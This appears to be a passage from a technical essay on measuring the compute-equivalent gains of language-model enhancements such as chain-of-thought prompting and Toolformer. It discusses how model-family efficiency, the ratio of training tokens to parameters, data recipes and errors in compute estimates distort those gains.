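The PaLM and Anthropic halves of the table share no tasks. The PaLM tasks mostly involve calculation or manipulating symbols, where writing out intermediate steps helps a lot. The Anthropic tasks mostly test knowledge and everyday reasoning. The one mathematical Anthropic dataset, AQuA, gave no usable figure. Even within the PaLM family, chain-of-thought prompting helped less on other mathematics and common-sense benchmarks than on those in the table.

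Each Anthropic gain is uncertain because it comes from a line through just two models. But all seven gains are below 3.4, the compute ratio between those models, so none required extrapolation. A gain of 1.2 means that prompting added about 15% as many points as the extra compute did, and a gain of 2 means about 57%. For a gain of 9, prompting would have had to add 1.8 times as many points as the extra compute. Random error is unlikely to have hidden an effect that large on all seven datasets.

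Davidson and colleagues also point out that Google trained the largest PaLM model on too little text for its size. It scored lower than a well-trained model with the same compute would have, so a smaller model with prompting could beat it more easily. A rough correction, worked out below, reduces the gain of 9 to about 4. Undertraining therefore probably explains part of the difference between the families, and the choice of tasks probably explains much of the rest. Confirming this would require testing both families on the same benchmarks.

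### Which differences cancel

Suppose family B is k times as efficient as family A at every scale, so that a B model with compute C scores as well as an A model with compute kC. If A's baseline curve is f(C), B's is f(kC). On a logarithmic compute axis, the two curves have the same shape, but B's is further left.

Now take a base model from family B with score p, and an enhancement that raises the score to p*. The base model's compute is f⁻¹(p)/k, and B's curve reaches the enhanced score at f⁻¹(p*)/k. Dividing the second by the first gives

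gain = f⁻¹(p*) / f⁻¹(p).

The factor k cancels, so a model from family A that rises from p to p* has the same gain, even though it took k times as much compute to train.

The factor k does not cancel if the researcher has no curve for family B and uses A's instead. The equivalent compute is then f⁻¹(p*), but the base model's actual compute is still f⁻¹(p)/k, so the estimated gain is k times the true gain.

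The choice of model family can change the estimated gain by about a factor of ten. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, compares three families that each used a fixed recipe at several sizes. DeepMind's Gopher models from 2021 reach the same HellaSwag scores as the Cerebras-GPT and Pythia models from 2023 with roughly a tenth of the compute. Using the Pythia curve to estimate the gain of an enhanced Gopher model would therefore overstate it about tenfold, and using the Gopher curve for an enhanced Pythia model would understate it by the same factor.

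If the base model's benchmark score p is available, we can remove k by dividing by f⁻¹(p), the compute at which the borrowed curve reaches p, instead of by the base model's actual compute.

Differences in slope between model families remain whichever denominator is used. If family A gains 10 points per tenfold increase in compute and family B gains 5, an enhancement that adds 10 points has a compute-equivalent gain of 10 in A and 100 in B. Both figures are correct, and they differ because the same increase in compute raises scores less in family B.

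Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues include one case where the model family matters and one where it hardly does. Their LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as their Transformer to reach a loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Suppose an enhancement lowers a model's loss from 3.4 to 2.5. Its gain is the compute needed for the lower loss divided by the compute needed for the higher one, so the gain measured with LSTMs is 29/7.9, or about 3.7, times the gain measured with Transformers. Their modern and older-style Transformers improved with compute at nearly the same rate, so either would give about the same gain.

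### Orca and Toolformer

Two of the 13 estimates by Davidson and colleagues compare models from different families, so k affects both.

Toolformer is a fine-tuned version of GPT-J, which took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP to train. It beat the largest GPT-3 model, which took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the bound of 20. The question-answering comparison was with OPT-66B and gave a bound of 7. If GPT-J is k times as efficient as GPT-3, the first bound should be 20/k, which is 10 if GPT-J is twice as efficient and 40 if it is half as efficient.

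One could estimate k here without training any models, by comparing GPT-J with OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, which took a similar amount of compute to train (about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP). If the two models get similar scores without tools, k is close to 1 at that scale. The comparison has to be repeated for each benchmark, because one family's training text may cover facts better while the other's covers mathematics better.

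Orca is harder to correct. It is built on a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which Meta trained on a trillion tokens with about 8 × 10²² FLOP, and it is compared with ChatGPT. The gain of 10 already depends on a guessed compute ratio between 4 and 24. If k could be anything from a third to 3, the range widens to between 1.3 and 72.

OpenAI had also already fine-tuned ChatGPT to follow instructions, so the estimate compares one enhanced model with another. An unenhanced model from the same family would probably have needed more compute to match Orca, which would make the gain higher. The larger LLaMA models would have been a better baseline, because they share Orca's pretraining recipe and Meta published their sizes and token counts.

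### Families that are not compute-optimal

The definition assumes compute-optimal training, but all PaLM models were trained on the same 780 billion tokens, which is about 90 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 1.4 for the largest. If the best ratio is about 20 at every size, a family trained on a fixed amount of text can be compute-optimal at no more than one size.

Krajewski and colleagues give a formula that shows the effect of this on benchmark scores:

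−ln Q = A/N^α + B/D^β.

As before, Q is the score, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term shrinks as N grows, and the second shrinks as D grows. The formula was fitted to models with five different ratios of tokens to parameters. On held-out models, which had either more compute or the highest ratio (160), the average error was 1.8 points.

This example uses PaLM's model sizes and amount of training text, but the coefficients are invented, so the scores are not PaLM's real ones. N and D are in billions, α and β are both 0.5, A is 2 and B is 8.9. These values make 20 tokens per parameter the best ratio at every size.

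| Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Score | Compute used (FLOP) | Least compute for the same score (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8.63 billion | 90 | 36.7% | 4.0 × 10²² | 3.1 × 10²² |
| 62.5 billion | 12 | 56.4% | 2.9 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 540 billion | 1.4 | 66.6% | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |

The largest model uses 2.2 times as much compute as it needs. If an enhancement raises the middle model's score to 66.6%, the compute-equivalent gain is 8.6 within this family but 4.0 if all the models are trained optimally.

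When α and β are equal, the wasted compute has a simple formula. If a model has r times the best number of tokens per parameter, it uses

W = [(r^(α/2) + r^(−α/2))/2]^(2/α)

times the least compute for its score. Too much text and too little text are equally wasteful. To correct a compute ratio between two models, one multiplies it by W for the smaller model and divides it by W for the larger one. The next table does this for several published bounds, again with α = 0.5. InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned to follow instructions.

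| Enhancement | Smaller and larger model | Tokens per parameter | Actual compute ratio | Corrected ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | PaLM 62B, PaLM 540B | 12, 1.4 | 8.6 | 4.0 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | PaLM 8B, PaLM 540B | 90, 1.4 | 63 | 37 |
| Few-shot prompting | GPT-3 6.7B, GPT-3 175B | 45, 1.7 | 26 | 14 |
| Toolformer | GPT-J, GPT-3 175B | 69, 1.7 | 21 | 12 |
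| InstructGPT | GPT-3 1.3B, GPT-3 175B | 230, 1.7 | 135 | 134 |

The InstructGPT bound barely changes, because the small model was trained on too much text by about the same factor as the large one was trained on too little. The other bounds fall by roughly half. These corrections depend on the invented exponent. In this example, the exponent for compute-optimal training is half of α, and Krajewski and colleagues' values for it ranged from 0.13 to 0.37. Across that range, the corrected ratio for PaLM 62B and 540B is between about 3 and 6.

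Training every model on the same amount of text also caps the family's scores, because the term B/D^β stays the same however large N becomes. In the example, no model trained on 780 billion tokens can score above 72.6%. If an enhancement raised the middle model's score to 75%, no amount of compute within the family could match it. On the curve for optimally trained models, the enhancement's compute-equivalent gain would be about 16.

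Companies now usually train models on more text than is compute-optimal, so that the models can be smaller and cheaper to run. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, write that frontier models are up to 100 times overtrained. If that means 100 times the best number of tokens per parameter, the formula implies that these models use up to about 9 times the necessary compute. But if every model in a family is overtrained to the same degree, this factor is another k, and it cancels. The gain is distorted only when the number of tokens per parameter changes along the curve, as it does in PaLM and GPT-3.

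### How much recipes differ

Patel and Han measured how much pretraining improved between 2019 and 2025. For each year, they took a published model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and a public training dataset. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens of pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more carefully filtered. Patel and Han trained models on many combinations of recipe and dataset, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

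At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer text made training 12.0 times as efficient, and the newer model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two effects were largely independent, since adding them explained 88% of the variation in scores between combinations of text and recipe. If they multiply, a 2025 family is about 44 times as efficient as a 2019 family. That is a factor of 1.9 a year, so comparing an enhanced model with a baseline family two years older could overstate the gain by a factor of about 3.5.

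The figure for text is uncertain. In their study of progress since 2012, Gundlach and colleagues reviewed earlier estimates and put the benefit of better data selection at no more than 3x, but called the evidence highly uncertain. Benchmark scores are also noisy for models this small, although Patel and Han repeated runs with different random starting values.

They also suspect that better text helps less as models grow, because a large model can learn from mediocre text too. Heavy filtering leaves less text, so a large model has to train on the same pages many times. If they are right, k changes with scale and doesn't fully cancel. Suppose the newer text is worth a factor of 12 in compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP but only 3 at 10²³ FLOP, with a steady decline in between. A gain of 10 in the older family would then become 15 in the newer one, and a gain of 100 would become about 230. The distortion is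 modest for small gains, and much smaller than the error of a factor of 3 to 12 from using the wrong family's curve.

Training text also matters because it affects whether loss can be used to compare models. In 2025, Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models with the same pretraining loss have the same capabilities as long as their training data are the same, even if their size, architecture or tokenizer differs. Lourie and colleagues build on this result in their 2026 work on small-scale experiments, using loss to compare model designs only when the data stay fixed. Patel and Han had to use benchmark scores instead of loss because they varied the data.

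To estimate a compute-equivalent gain, you can use the same curve to convert loss to benchmark scores for two families trained on the same text. You then only have to fit a separate curve from compute to loss for each family, which takes fewer models. Families trained on different text can't share the conversion, because a family trained on a lot of mathematics may solve more GSM8K problems than another with the same loss, and its scores may also rise at a different rate.

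### Errors in the compute figures

Many baseline curves rely on outside estimates of training compute. An error that multiplies every estimate for a family by the same factor doesn't change the compute-equivalent gain, because the gain is a ratio. If the estimates are all three times too high, so are both the equivalent compute and the base model's compute, and the error cancels.

Errors in the compute estimates change the gain when they differ between the base model and the models used to fit the curve. If only the base model's estimate is three times too high, the gain comes out three times too low, whereas if only the other models' estimates are three times too high, the gain comes out three times too high.

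Errors that grow with model size are worse, because they change the slope. Suppose two unenhanced models are supposed to differ in compute by a factor of 10 but really differ by a factor of 2.5. The effect on the gain depends on how many points the enhancement adds compared with the extra compute:

| Points from the enhancement, relative to points from extra compute | Estimated gain | True gain |
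| --- | --- | --- |
| Half as many | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| The same number | 10 | 2.5 |
| One and a half times as many | 32 | 4.0 |

Errors in estimates of training compute are a real concern for Claude. Kaplan writes that public estimates have typically been too high and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Willison (2025) reports an earlier correction, quoting a writer whom Anthropic had contacted to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model.

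Outside estimates of training compute may be too high by different factors for different Claude models. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI training costs, had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, he says that about a quarter of that is now plausible. But he notes that Anthropic said "most" models, so the largest, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10²⁶. If estimates are four times too high for the middle of the family and about right for the top, the curve of score against compute is too steep between them, and a gain calculated there is too low.

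His revision also shows how such errors arise. One factor of 2 comes from assuming fewer chips, and another from assuming that Anthropic used 16-bit arithmetic, which runs at half the speed of 8-bit on those chips. Even an outsider who knows how many chips a company has must guess the number format, which the company may change from one generation to the next.

Errors in compute estimates may also differ between companies. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish believes that the company trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he can't see their figures. If he is right, estimates for GPT or Gemini may not be too high by the same factor as those for Claude, and a curve that mixes Claude with other families would combine uneven compute errors with real differences in efficiency.

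"Less than 10²⁶" is also only an upper limit, so it can't be plotted as a point on a curve. It could give a lower bound on a Claude model's gain, because dividing by a smaller compute figure gives a larger gain. But that would require a reliable baseline curve for Claude, which needs compute figures that Anthropic hasn't published.

### Repeating the calculation with a second family

Anyone publishing a gain should state the model family, the number of training tokens per parameter for each model, and whether the compute figures come from the developer or from outside estimates. If they are estimates, it helps to recalculate the gain after halving and doubling each one separately. Changing them all by the same factor would hide the effect of errors in individual estimates, because that factor cancels.

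The best test is to apply the same enhancement to a second model family on the same benchmark, starting from a base model with a similar score. Ideally, the second family should have different training text, because two families trained on nearly the same web pages could show similar gains even if other families would not.

If nobody can run the enhancement on the second family, its baseline scores still allow an estimate of the gain there. Suppose an enhancement raises a score from 40 to 52. In a family whose score rises 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, the compute-equivalent gain is 10x. In a family with a slope of 8 points, the same improvement is equivalent to about 32x. This estimate assumes that the enhancement would also add 12 points in the second family, which running it would test.

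The published result should then be "10 to 32", with the family named beside each figure. An average would be misleading because neither family has that value. The chain-of-thought figures for PaLM and Anthropic's models should stay separate, because a single range would make the difference between them look like an effect of model family when it may come mainly from the tasks.
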